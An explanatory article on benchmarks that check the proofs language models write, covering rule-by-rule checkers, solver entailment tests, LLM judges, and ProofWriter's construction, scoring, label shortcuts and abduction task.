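# Formally checkable reasoning benchmarks: verifying the proofs that language models write

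## What it means to check a proof rather than judge it

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model, a program trained to continue text, draws conclusions from information. Most such benchmarks compare the model's final answer with a stored one. A smaller group requires a proof, which is a sequence or tree of steps leading from given premises to a conclusion, where each step cites what it depends on. If the steps have a regular enough form, a program called a proof checker can check them one at a time and accept the proof only if every step follows by the stated rules.

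The idea of formally checking proofs is much older than language models. Gottlob Frege published a formal system for logic in 1879. The modern descendants of such systems are proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs written in an artificial language and sometimes help construct them (Harrison, *Formal Proof*, 2008). Since about 2020, researchers have also used such proofs to grade language models.

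### One right answer, reached badly

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, tested models on small puzzles in plain English. One of them, cut down and reworded, has two facts about Bob, who is big and round, and four rules:

- Anyone big is rough.
- Anyone rough is green.
- Anyone both big and round is blue.
- Anyone both young and round is kind.

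Is Bob green? The right answer is yes. Suppose a model argues like this:

1. Bob is big and round (given).
2. So Bob is blue (from line 1, since anyone both big and round is blue).
3. So Bob is green (from line 2, since anyone rough is green).

Line 3 is a mistake because the rule it cites applies to rough people, and line 2 established only that Bob is blue. A correct proof derives "rough" from "big", and then "green" from "rough".

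A scoring method that passes this argument commits a false acceptance, which means passing an invalid proof. Failing a valid proof is a false rejection. A method could make that error on a second argument, "Bob is big, so Bob is green", which is valid but terse. It cites the rules about big and rough people but omits the intermediate step that Bob is rough. The five scoring methods in common use give different results on these two arguments.

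| Way of scoring | Faulty argument, through "blue" | Terse valid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Accepts | Accepts |
| Exact match with a stored proof | Rejects | Rejects |
| Rule-by-rule checking | Rejects at line 3 | Rejects, since no single rule leads from big to green |
| Solver tests whether each step follows | Rejects if it sees only the cited lines, accepts if it sees the whole puzzle | Accepts |
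| Person or language model as judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |

Final-answer scoring is easy and works in any subject with stored answers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, object that it credits right answers that rest on spurious inferences, and that mathematicians do not normally accept results on that basis. Guessing also earns substantial credit when the only answers are true and false. Clark and colleagues balanced the two, so random guessing would score 50%.

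The opposite error, a false rejection, is less obvious. *SymStep* (2026) gives an example of a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, that correctly identifies Adam as the engineer but then lists him as the teacher in the last line. The scorer marks the whole puzzle wrong. Whether this is a false rejection depends on what the benchmark is for, since the answer is wrong but most of the deductions are correct.

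Exact match gives credit only if the output is identical to a gold proof, a proof stored with the benchmark as correct. But one conclusion can have many proofs. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), a benchmark of proofs over English rules, reports more than 3,000 possible proofs for some questions. Its puzzles are small enough that it could store every one. A benchmark with a single gold proof per question rejects every other valid proof, and an ordinary mathematical theorem has no finite list of proofs to store. False acceptances should be rarer, because they require a mistake in the gold proof or a comparison that skips part of the output.

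### The checking procedure

Rule-by-rule checking does without a stored proof. The checker receives the premises, the permitted rules, the goal and the proof, and takes the lines in order:

1. Look up everything the line cites. Each item must be a premise or a line that the checker has already accepted.
2. Apply the named rule to the cited items. The result must be the sentence on this line.
3. If either test fails, stop and report the line.
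4. After the last line, compare it with the goal, and accept the proof only if they are the same.

*Gödel for Goldilocks* (2014) describes essentially this procedure for formal systems in general, where each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a rule. A typical rule is modus ponens, which derives "q" from "p" and "if p then q". In the argument about Bob, the checker accepts lines 1 and 2. At line 3 it looks for "Bob is rough" among the cited items, does not find it, and stops. How convincing the text sounds does not affect the result. This is structural verification, in which a program checks the parts of an output and the links between them.

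A correctly programmed checker can still accept a bad proof if its rules are bad. Frege's system, for example, contained a contradiction, now known as Russell's paradox, so a checker for it would have accepted proofs of any statement, true or false. In benchmarks, the goal is more likely to be wrong than the rules. If someone mistranslated the English question into the formal language, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

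A proof checker can easily reject a sound argument over a skipped line or a mistyped label. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a checker that tolerates small surface slips and reports the first substantive error, which distinguishes failed arguments from clumsily written ones. This design requires someone to decide in advance which slips count as small.

Checking is usually far easier than finding. Harrison writes Proves(*m*, *n*) for "*m* is a valid proof of statement *n*". A program can decide this for any *m* and *n*. Whether a statement has a proof at all is a different question:

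Provable(*n*) = there is some *m* such that Proves(*m*, *n*).

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide whether a proof exists for every statement of first-order logic, the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and" and "not". A program can try every candidate proof in turn. It will eventually find a proof if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't.

When a proof exists, finding it can take far more work than checking it. For example, if the proof takes eight steps and ten different moves are available at each one, there are 10⁸, or a hundred million, sequences of moves to consider, while the checker reads eight lines. So a benchmark can grade proofs that its makers could not have found themselves. This gap doesn't exist for every problem, because some, like Bob's puzzle, are so small that a program can derive everything that follows from them almost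 at once.

### Letting a solver decide whether a step follows

A rule checker checks whether a step applies a permitted rule. A solver, a program that decides or searches for logical consequences, can check more broadly whether the step's premises entail its conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion if it is true in every situation where they are all true. This is written Γ ⊨ *q*, where Γ is the set of premises and *q* is the conclusion.

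Solvers usually test whether *q* follows from Γ by adding the denial of *q* to Γ and looking for a situation that makes all the statements true. If there is none, *q* follows. In the example of Bob, the solver adds "Bob is not green." But Bob is big, so he is rough, and therefore green. This contradicts the added statement, so "Bob is green" follows. *LogicTrack* (2026) applies this test to each step as a model writes it. *VeriCoT* (2025) uses the solver Z3 to apply an entailment test to the steps of a chain of thought.

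For first-order logic, the two approaches can reach the same conclusions, because there are rule systems that prove every conclusion the premises entail and no others. They differ in how large a step they allow. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, start from the premises that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores and carnivores are mammals. A model that next writes "Fae is a mammal" has skipped "Fae is a carnivore". A model that writes "cats are mammals" has combined two general rules, which modus ponens alone does not allow. A checker that permits only one use of modus ponens per line rejects both steps, while an entailment test accepts them.

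The entailment test seems fairer here because it allows steps to skip obvious lines, as people often do, but it sets no limit on how much a step can skip. A solver given the whole puzzle accepts the one-line proof "Bob is green" because that follows from the puzzle, so the benchmark is back to scoring final answers. Line 3 of the faulty argument passes for the same reason. The premises given to the solver therefore matter at least as much as the choice of solver. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) tests each step against the full set of premises, and by that definition line 3 is valid. *LogicTrack* builds its test from the components of the individual step, which is much closer to checking whether the stated reasons support the stated conclusion.

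*Rewarding Novel Deductions* guards against padding by separating steps that make progress from steps that repeat earlier ones or would hold whatever the puzzle's premises were.

If the premises contradict each other, a solver will accept any conclusion. For example, if a puzzle contains both "Bob is big" and "Bob is not big", no situation makes all its premises true. Every conclusion is then trivially entailed, so the solver will accept both "Bob is green" and "Bob is not green". A separate consistency test catches this. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* counts a step as valid only if it is also consistent with the premises, *VeriCoT* requires a consistent set of premises, and *LogicTrack* records contradictions alongside its verdicts. Many rule systems also allow any conclusion from a contradiction, but their proofs have to cite the two contradictory lines, so a reader can see how the conclusion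 was reached.

Solvers also reject some valid steps. One cause is formalisation, the translation of a statement from ordinary language into a formal one, which a model does in these systems. *LogicTrack* repeats the translation if the result is malformed, but a mistranslation can be well-formed, and it can then lead the solver to accept a bad step or reject a good one. Another cause is knowledge that the writer took for granted. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that "Tom is thin" guarantees "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean, so a solver given only symbols cannot connect the two. *VeriCoT* tries to generate supporting premises from the source text, and labels the step ungrounded if it cannot. This rescues good steps, but any added premise could also allow a bad one through. Finally, to test a large leap, the solver has to search for a proof, and it may stop without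 an answer.

### People and language models as judges

Most mathematics has never been checked with any of this machinery. Referees read a proof and decide whether it persuades them, and they make mistakes. Harrison quotes the mathematician J. E. Littlewood on a paper written with Offord, in which a dropped plus sign made a formula false and the published argument relied on that formula. The final result was still true, as in Bob's case, but this argument appeared in a leading journal. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for a decade before anyone found the flaw.

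Judges can also be too strict. Harrison notes that it is partly subjective whether an omission is a gap or a fair use of common background, so two competent referees can disagree about the same valid proof.

An LLM judge is a language model asked to grade another model's text. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the judge to check the proof line by line for unjustified claims and not to accept phrases like "clearly". Another prompt tells it to look for appeals to intuition. The judge then returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. The great advantage of this method is that the proof can stay in ordinary mathematical prose. But the judge still has to decide which facts are too trivial to need a proof. It may also fail a valid argument written in a casual style or pass an invalid one written like a careful textbook, and these errors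 directly affect the benchmark's scores.

### Valid steps and true premises

None of the formal methods tests whether the premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls an argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. It gives the example that all toasters are made of gold and all things made of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A proof checker correctly accepts this argument, which is valid but unsound. An argument can also be invalid even though its premises and conclusion are true. One such argument is that every pope lives at the Vatican and John Paul II lives there, so he is a pope. Every line was true while he was pope, but the argument is invalid because someone who isn't a pope, such as a gardener,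 could live there too.

Benchmark designers often invent their premises. The answer to a question like "Is Bob green?" then can't be looked up, so a model is less likely to recall it instead of deriving it.

### Facts, rules and missing information

In puzzles like Bob's, a fact is a plain statement about something ("Bob is big"). A rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion ("anyone both young and round is kind"). Negation is the denial of a statement ("Bob is not kind"), and it raises a difficulty that facts and rules do not.

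Suppose the question is whether Bob is kind. The rule applies only if Bob is young, and the puzzle doesn't establish whether he is. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever cannot be proved counts as false, so Bob is not kind. People read a railway timetable the same way when they assume that an unlisted train does not run. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is "unknown". Clark and colleagues used the closed-world assumption, and Tafjord and colleagues built versions of their data for both.

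The choice changes what a checker has to do. In a closed world, "Bob is not kind" rests on the absence of a proof that he is kind, a form of inference that logicians call negation as failure. The checker can't look up an earlier line to verify this step, so it has to search the whole puzzle and confirm that no proof of "Bob is kind" exists. An ordinary entailment test would reject the step, because there are situations in which Bob is young and therefore kind. Adding the fact "Bob is young" also reverses the conclusion, whereas in ordinary deduction extra premises never cancel a conclusion.

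### Abduction

Abduction is fragile in the same way. It means finding a hypothesis that, together with what is known, would explain or entail an observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row. Someone then sees them jogging together, and the best explanation seems to be that they have made up. The evidence doesn't guarantee this, because they might be former business partners with money matters to settle. Learning that they are would weaken the inference.

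A narrower, logical version is easier for a program to check. In the open-world reading of Bob's puzzle, "Bob is kind" is unknown, and the task is to find a single missing fact, other than the statement itself, that would make it provable. "Bob is young" is such a fact. To check that answer, a program adds the fact to the puzzle, confirms that the premises are still consistent, and looks for a proof of "Bob is kind". This shows that the hypothesis is sufficient, but not that it is the best one available, as the inference about Tim and Harry required. To decide which hypothesis is best, philosophers usually appeal to virtues such as simplicity and generality, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that none of these is particularly well understood.

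## ProofWriter: proofs over rules written in English

ProofWriter is the name of both a dataset and the models that Tafjord and colleagues trained on it. The dataset contains small sets of English facts and rules with questions about them, and it stores proofs as well as answers. A separate task asks for a missing fact. ProofWriter grew out of RuleTaker, the dataset that contains the puzzle about Bob, and its puzzles are similar. Asking for proofs made these puzzles hard again for models. RuleTaker's models output only "true" or "false", and one that Clark and colleagues trained on questions of every depth answered 99.2% of them correctly.

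### From logic programs to template English

Clark and colleagues generated each puzzle in formal logic, then used simple templates to turn the facts, rules and questions into English. A program drew 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random, which together make up a theory. Half the questions concern theories about people and their attributes, such as "blue" or "rough". The other half add relations between animals, such as a rabbit chasing a bald eagle. A reasoning program applied the rules repeatedly until nothing new followed, and recorded every conclusion with its proofs.

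The program made four kinds of question: statements it had proved ("Bob is green", answer true), negations of those statements ("Bob is not green", false), statements it could not prove ("Bob is kind", false under the closed-world assumption), and negations of those ("Bob is not kind", true).

Each provable question also has a proof depth, the number of rule applications on the longest branch of its shallowest proof. "Bob is big" has depth 0 because the puzzle states it, and "Bob is green" has depth 2. Clark and colleagues made five sets of 100,000 questions, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5.

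Tafjord and colleagues kept this design and called the sets D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5. They built a closed-world and an open-world version of every set, with about 500,000 questions of each kind across the five sets. A theory in D5 has nine or ten provable conclusions on average, and 21 at most.

They also corrected three faults in the original theories with negation:

- Some theories contained negative facts or conclusions, such as "Bob is not red". These are redundant in a closed world, and Datalog, the rule language behind the puzzles, does not allow them.
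- Some rules had a condition like "if someone is not blue" and a conclusion about Bob. A program can apply such a rule only if it knows everyone that "someone" might refer to.
- A bug had let through a few theories in which negation runs in a circle. Suppose that one rule makes Bob cold if he is not kind, and another makes him kind if he is not cold. Either could then be true, and "Bob is kind" has two defensible answers.

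Tafjord and colleagues generated new theories without these faults for the closed-world version. The open-world version still has negative facts and conclusions, because under its rules the absence of "Bob is red" does not mean that Bob is not red.

### A three-step proof as a line of text

The main example in *ProofWriter* asks whether Charlie is quiet. Five of the theory's sentences matter, given here in shorter wording:

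- fact5: Charlie is big.
- fact16: Charlie is blue.
- rule11: Anyone blue is kind.
- rule12: Anyone kind is young.
- rule18: Anyone big and young is quiet.

The proof has three steps:

1. Charlie is kind (from fact16 and rule11).
2. Charlie is young (from line 1 and rule12).
3. Charlie is quiet (from fact5, line 2 and rule18).

A language model outputs a string and not a tree, so Tafjord and colleagues encoded the proof like this:

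`# rule18%conc1 & fact5 # rule12%conc2 # rule11%conc3 fact16`

The "%" attaches a rule to the conclusion it yields. The "#" introduces a rule together with whatever satisfies its conditions, and "&" joins two conditions. The string runs backwards from the goal: rule18 yields conc1 from fact5 and conc2, rule12 yields conc2 from conc3, and rule11 yields conc3 from fact16. A key at the end defines conc1 as "Charlie is quiet", conc2 as "Charlie is young" and conc3 as "Charlie is kind". The string needs no brackets because each symbol takes a fixed number of items after it. On the dataset's web page, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) show the released proofs in a more readable notation with brackets and arrows.

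A checker would start at the end of the string, where the facts are:

1. For conc3, the checker finds fact16 in the theory. The only condition of rule11 is being blue, and fact16 meets it for Charlie. The result is "Charlie is kind", which agrees with the key.
2. For conc2, the only condition of rule12 is being kind, and the checker has just accepted that for Charlie. The result is "Charlie is young", which also agrees.
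3. For conc1, rule18 has two conditions, and the same person has to meet both. Charlie is big by fact5 and young by conc2. The result is "Charlie is quiet", which is the statement in question, so the checker accepts the proof.

The theory also contains the fact that Erin is young. If a model cited that fact instead of conc2, the checker would reject the last step, because it does not follow from Charlie being big and Erin being young that anyone is quiet.

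Closed-world proofs can also use negation as failure, and for those steps the checker would have to search the whole theory.

### Matching one of thousands of gold proofs

The published scores come from exact match, not a step-by-step check. A proof earns credit if its facts, rules and links are identical to those of any one gold proof, and otherwise scores zero. Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) had introduced this rule in *PRover* for an earlier model on the RuleTaker data.

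This is fair only because the dataset stores every possible proof. Some questions about a couple of dozen sentences have thousands of proofs, because the numbers of ways to prove each condition multiply. If a rule has two conditions and the theory allows eight ways to prove each, the rule's conclusion has 8 × 8 = 64 proofs. If another rule needs two such conclusions, its own conclusion has 64 × 64 = 4,096 proofs.

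Such questions seem to be rare. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, computed which rule applications occur in every possible proof of a statement. In a sample of 300 ProofWriter questions at depth 5, the smallest proof had an average of 5.05 steps, of which 4.74 were unavoidable, so a question labelled depth 5 does take about five steps. In FLD×2, another generated dataset, depth-5 problems have only about two unavoidable steps. They also derived the answers to all 11,376 True/False questions in their audit, and every answer matched the stored label. However, they found a lack of variety, with 85% to 90% of the facts in the theories never used and the depth-5 questions drawing on only 42 combinations of required rule types.

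A formal reasoner produced the gold proofs, so if a model's proof matches one, the cited facts and rules do prove the answer. A model should not lose credit for choosing an unusual route, because the list of gold proofs is meant to be complete. Exact match is therefore close to proof checking for this small rule language.

Three gaps remain. The first is that Tafjord and colleagues left intermediate conclusions out of the comparison, because PRover does not generate them. A model could have written "Charlie is white" for conc2 and still earned full credit, as long as it cited the right facts and rules in the right places.

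Second, a nearly correct proof gets the same score as a nonsensical one. Saha and colleagues found that PRover got about six of the seven links right in an average depth-5 proof, but only 65.1% of its depth-5 proofs were entirely correct.

Third, many questions have no proof to match. The D5 test set has about 2,000 questions at each depth and another 8,000 that are unprovable. On those, Tafjord and colleagues' model is marked correct for outputting "None". PRover's data instead contains a "failed proof", the shallowest failed branch of the search. One failed branch does not show that a statement is unprovable, because every other branch has to fail too. So scores at a given depth are more informative than averages over the whole set.

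### Writing the whole proof, or one step at a time

PRover treats a proof as a set of yes-or-no decisions. It has one classifier for the answer, another for whether each fact or rule belongs in the proof, and a third for the links between them. An optimiser then picks the most probable links that form a connected graph. All three classifiers share one language model, but the answer does not depend on the proof.

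Tafjord and colleagues instead trained T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, to generate proofs as text. They did this in two ways. The all-at-once model reads the theory and the question, and outputs the answer followed by the whole proof. The iterative model learns only to make single inferences, and a simple program runs it in a loop:

1. The model reads the theory and outputs one new conclusion that follows by a single rule, along with the facts and the rule it used.
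2. The program adds the conclusion to the theory as another sentence.
3. The program repeats this until the model outputs "None".
4. The program looks for the question among the conclusions. If it is there, the answer is true. If its denial is there, the answer is false. If neither is there, the answer is "unknown" in an open world, while in a closed world a positive statement counts as false and a negative one as true.
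5. The program joins the one-step proofs into a full proof.

The iterative model derives conclusions without being given the question, so it may waste steps on Erin when the question is about Charlie. Each new sentence also lengthens the theory, and T5's default input limit was 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). But hiding the goal helps prevent one kind of error. In *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) describe how models that are given the goal often generate an invalid step that leads straight to it. They gave their own model the goal but trained a second model to score the validity of each step. Without the second model, the method failed completely on RuleTaker.

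### The results in 2020

At depth 5, PRover and ProofWriter were equally good at answering and far apart at proving. The table gives percentages for depth-5 questions.

| Model | Greatest depth in training | Test data | Answers right | Proofs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRover | 5 | Original RuleTaker | 99.3 | 65.1 |
| ProofWriter, all-at-once | 5 | Original RuleTaker | 99.3 | 86.4 |
| ProofWriter, all-at-once | 5 | Open-world | 100 | 91.4 |
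| ProofWriter, all-at-once | 3 | Open-world | 93.7 | 35.1 |
| ProofWriter, iterative | 3 | Open-world | 98.8 | 86.4 |
| ProofWriter, all-at-once | 3 | Closed-world | 72.9 | 27.4 |
| ProofWriter, iterative | 3 | Closed-world | 98.9 | 87.8 |

PRover gave the right answer without a matching proof on about a third of the depth-5 questions. It would have ranked level with ProofWriter on a benchmark that scored only answers.

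The rows for models trained to depth 3 show how well they write proofs longer than any they had seen. The all-at-once model got 93.7% of the open-world answers right but only 35.1% of the proofs. The iterative model did much better on the proofs because it makes one inference at a time, and a single inference looks much the same in a long proof as in a short one. This advantage is limited to proofs longer than those in training. When the all-at-once model had trained on depth-5 questions, it beat the iterative model on proofs, by 91.4% to 86.4% in the open-world version.

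A model can get more answers right than another model but fewer proofs. Tafjord and colleagues repeated the closed-world test of the all-at-once model with a smaller T5 of 770 million parameters, also trained to depth 3. At depth 5, the smaller model got 92.3% of the answers right, against 72.9% for the large one, but only 12.4% of the proofs, against 27.4%.

The iterative method also did better on hand-written rules about birds and electrical circuits, which none of the models was trained on. It got 97.0% of the proofs right, compared with 84.5% for the all-at-once model and 80.5% for PRover.

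### Asking the model to confirm its own steps

A proof that the all-at-once model writes may have little to do with how it got the answer. To test this, Tafjord and colleagues gave the model only the facts and rule cited in each step, one step at a time, and asked whether the step's conclusion was true. In Charlie's case, for one step they would give it "Charlie is kind" and "Kind people are young", and ask whether Charlie is young. They counted a proof as verified if the model agreed with every step.

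The model confirmed almost all its correct proofs at depths seen in training. For the model trained to depth 5, 91.4% of depth-5 open-world proofs matched a gold proof, and 90.8% both matched and passed this test. For the model trained only to depth 3, the figures on the same depth-5 proofs were 35.1% and 16.4%, so more than half of its matching proofs contained a step that the model did not confirm. Tafjord and colleagues link passing this test to writing the right intermediate conclusions, which exact match did not measure. The model had apparently learned to cite the right facts and rules in the right order without always working out what followed from them.

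The test uses the model to check its own work. That was probably safe here, since the model was almost perfect on one-step questions without distracting sentences, but a rule checker could have done this without assuming that the model checks correctly. In the closed-world version, the test was also only partial, because confirming a statement assumed false requires the full theory.

Tafjord and colleagues called a proof "faithful" if it reflects the inferences the model actually made, instead of a justification produced afterwards. Every proof from the iterative method is faithful in this sense, because the program finds the answer among the conclusions the model has derived. If the model had not derived "Charlie is kind", the answer would have changed unless the model had reached "Charlie is quiet" by another route. The all-at-once model writes its answer before its proof, and nothing in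 the procedure makes the answer depend on the proof. Passing the confirmation test shows that the model accepts the steps when queried, but not that it used them to reach the answer.

Faithful proofs can still be wrong. About 14% of the iterative model's depth-5 proofs in the open-world version matched no gold proof, although the model had taken every step in them. For example, the model can derive a true conclusion but cite the wrong fact for it. The definition of faithfulness also applies only at the level of sentences, so it does not cover how the network gets from a theory to a single new conclusion. When the answer is "unknown", the definition does not apply, because the model stops without producing a proof of the answer.

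### ProofWriter as a test of labels

Many recent papers use ProofWriter's questions but not its proofs. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses 600 open-world questions at depth 5 and has models choose between true, false and unknown. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) samples 500 questions from depths 1 to 5 and has models judge whether a conclusion follows. *Prove What You Can* (2026) uses 225 questions, 45 at each depth from 1 to 5, with the three labels in equal numbers. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) uses ProofWriter as a test of open-world deduction.

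A label score measures different things depending on how the label was produced. In *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a model translates the puzzle into a formal language, and a solver decides whether the statement is entailed, contradicted or neither. The solver does the deduction, so the score mostly reflects the quality of the translation. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) has models reason in up to 25 written steps and then state a truth value on the last line. Models are instructed to give their best judgement if they can't finish in 25 steps. Only the truth value is scored, not the written steps, which a checker could have examined.

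Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, without having it write any reasoning. They compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible labels. Before any extra training, it scored 40.3% on open-world questions, where chance is 33.3%. Training on synthetic proofs that gradually required it to look further ahead raised this to 54.9%, while the same amount of training without the gradual increase gave 40.6%. On closed-world questions, where chance is about 50%, the gradual training gave 67.9%. These scores measure how much deduction the model can do before it writes anything, which is a different ability from writing a proof.

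Some work departs from the label-only pattern. *LogicTrack* uses solvers to audit written reasoning on eight datasets, including ProofWriter. FoVer, which also checks reasoning with formal tools, has used ProofWriter as test data.

Dropping the proofs exposes two weaknesses in the labels. One is a shortcut, a feature of the data that lets a model score well without the intended reasoning. Juran and colleagues found a negated statement in 96% of the questions with the answer false and in only 7% of those with the answer true. A rule that answers "false" whenever the statement contains a negation, and "true" otherwise, scores 94.5% on these two classes without looking at the theory. The likely cause is the way RuleTaker made its questions:

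| Question | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proved statement ("Bob is green") | True | True |
| Its denial ("Bob is not green") | False | False |
| Unprovable statement ("Bob is kind") | False | Unknown |
| Its denial ("Bob is not kind") | True | Unknown |

In the closed-world column, the answer to a question containing "not" is as likely to be true as false. In the open-world column, the answers in the last two rows become "unknown", and the answer to any remaining question containing "not" is almost always false. The exceptions come from theories that contain negative facts or conclusions.

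This shortcut has already affected a comparison of training data. Juran and colleagues trained models on two kinds of synthetic data, and the models trained on FLD×2-style data scored higher on ProofWriter at every model size, mostly because of the negation cue. On the 22 test problems where the cue gives the wrong answer, the models trained on the other kind scored higher. Although 22 problems is a small sample, the reversal is a reason not to read much into the overall score.

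The other weakness is that the share of "unknown" answers depends on depth. Huang and colleagues report that it falls from 69% at depth 0 to 3% at depth 5, because the dataset assigns unprovable questions a depth based on how far the proof search went before failing. They therefore drew equal numbers of each label at every depth. Without this balancing, an open-world test at depth 5 is nearly a choice between true and false, and a model could score roughly 90% using only the negation cue, if the cue is as strong there as overall. The cue would not help with the proofs, because a model that answers "false" on seeing "not" still has to find the facts and rules that prove the answer.

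### How much room is left

Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish two kinds of saturation. Ceiling saturation begins when the strongest two or three models score around 95% or more. Discriminative saturation, which makes a benchmark useless for telling models apart, begins when most models score above 90%.

Models trained on the data saturated ProofWriter's labels from the start. The RuleTaker model, PRover and ProofWriter all scored above 99% in 2020. The evidence for general-purpose models is less direct, but depth 5 is now shallow for the best of them. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested frontier models on deductions up to depth 22. Most declined sharply only after depth 10, and GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16. Juran and colleagues generated English logic problems with up to 20 unavoidable steps. On these problems,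 DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors on provable or refutable statements, and Gemma-4-31B scored at least 95% at every depth.

Another capable model, gpt-oss-120b, did worse in the same test. On problems with four to seven unavoidable steps, it scored only 40% at low reasoning effort and 45% at high effort. It usually failed by reporting that a premise was missing when the text contained it. These scores and Qwen3-1.7B's 54.9% suggest that the strongest models have very probably reached the ceiling on ProofWriter's labels, but that the labels can still separate weaker models and models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning.

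The proof task has had less attention. In the original open-world results, the best proof score at depth 5 was 91.4%, from a model trained on proofs of that depth. A current model that reliably deduces to depth 10 should be able to write most of these proofs, but a label score doesn't show whether it can.

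## ProofWriter's abduction task: finding the missing fact

In ProofWriter's abduction task, the model receives a theory and a statement that the theory does not prove, and it must name every fact that would make the statement provable if added alone. The statement itself does not count. If no single fact is enough, the right answer is "None". Tafjord and colleagues call this single-fact abduction, and they built it only for the open-world version of their data.

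Suppose the puzzle about Bob also mentions Carol, and says only that she is round. The four rules are the same as before. "Carol is green" is then unknown, and two facts would each settle it:

- "Carol is rough" proves it in one step, because rough people are green.
- "Carol is big" proves it in two, because big people are rough.

Adding "Carol is blue" proves nothing new about Carol, because no rule has "blue" as a condition. It is a tempting wrong answer because Bob is both blue and green, and Carol would be both as well if she were big.

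### Building the answer key

Each theory has few people and attributes, so Tafjord and colleagues could find the answers by brute force. For every possible pair of a statement and a candidate fact, a program added the fact to the formal theory and ran a theorem prover to check whether the statement now followed.

The search for the missing fact is small. One theory in Tafjord and colleagues' paper has four people and seven attributes, which gives 28 positive statements. Four of these are already in the theory and one is the question, which leaves 23 positive candidates to test.

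That example also shows how a key can go wrong. The question is whether Dave is rough, and the theory says only that he is round. The rules that matter are:

- Anyone white is smart.
- Anyone young is smart.
- Anyone smart is rough.

The printed answer lists two missing facts, "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart", and the text also gives the total as two. But "Dave is white" works too, since it makes him smart and therefore rough. The paper does not explain the omission, which may be limited to the printed example. If the dataset has the same omission, a model that found all three facts would be marked wrong when its answer was scored by exact match with the key.

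Alternatively, a checker could ignore the answer key and test each fact in the model's answer, as with "Bob is young" earlier. It would add the fact to the theory, check for consistency and look for a proof. It would also have to reject answers that merely repeat the question or state a rule, such as "Anyone round is rough".

This would accept all three facts about Dave, but it would not show that the list is complete or that "None" is correct. To show either, the checker also has to try the remaining candidates, which amounts to rebuilding the answer key. So the two methods should agree on ProofWriter, and where they disagree, the key probably has a mistake.

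Comparing an answer with the stored one and re-running the prover can give different verdicts much more often on a benchmark that stores one answer per question. If the stored answer for Carol were "Carol is rough", a comparison would reject "Carol is big", although adding that fact also makes the statement provable. Re-running the prover would avoid this false rejection.

### A trained model's results in 2020

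Tafjord and colleagues trained T5-11B on the abduction version of their depth-3 data and scored it in two ways. Perfect-set accuracy gives credit only if the model names exactly the facts in the key. F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the model's facts that are in the key, with recall, the share of the key that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

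A model that answered only "Carol is rough" would have 100% precision and 50% recall, so its F1 would be 67% and its perfect-set score would be zero.

On the depth-3 test set, the model reached an F1 of 97.4 and a perfect-set accuracy of 94.5%. On the depth-5 set, which it had not trained on, the figures were 97.3 and 93.5%. These averages mostly reflect easy cases, since about two thirds of the missing facts in the depth-3 key complete a proof of a single step, and the answer to about 30% of the questions is "None". Recall fell as the completed proof got deeper:

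| Depth of the completed proof | Facts in key, depth-3 set | Recall (%) | Facts in key, depth-5 set | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,813 | 98.5 | 4,731 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 1,719 | 96.2 | 1,986 | 96.2 |
| 3 | 688 | 90.3 | 915 | 92.8 |
| 4 | 153 | 75.8 | 330 | 82.7 |
| 5 | 19 | 36.8 | 96 | 78.1 |

Deeper completions were clearly harder for the model, but I would not read much into the steepness of the last drop. The 36.8% is only 7 facts out of 19, and the same model found 75 of the 96 depth-5 facts in the other test set.

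The model did worse on hand-written theories that it had not trained on. It had perfect scores on the two bird sets, which have only 14 questions each, but was weaker on the electrical circuits. It is unclear how much weaker because the paper's figures conflict. The main text has an F1 of 64% and an accuracy of 62% for one electricity theory, but the lowest scores in the detailed results are 81.8% and 76.3%.

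Even the better figures may overstate the model's ability. The questions in the hand-written sets have 0.24 missing facts on average, so the correct answer must be "None" for at least about 76% of them. A program that always answered "None" would therefore reach at least that perfect-set accuracy, compared with the model's 83.5%.

### AbductionRules: one answer by design

In *AbductionRules*, Young, Bao and colleagues (2022) wanted a model to give one direct explanation instead of listing every possible one. Every rule in their dataset has three conditions. The animal or person in question meets exactly two of them, and the model has to supply the third. In one example, a squirrel is quiet, nice and kind, and things that are smart, kind and quiet are round. The observation is that the squirrel is round, so the missing fact is "The squirrel is smart."

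This makes the task narrower than ProofWriter's. The model never has to chain rules, decide how many answers there are, or recognise that there is none. A single stored answer is also safer here than it would be for Carol. In the examples Young and colleagues print, no rule's conclusion is a condition of another rule, so there is no second route to the observation through an earlier step.

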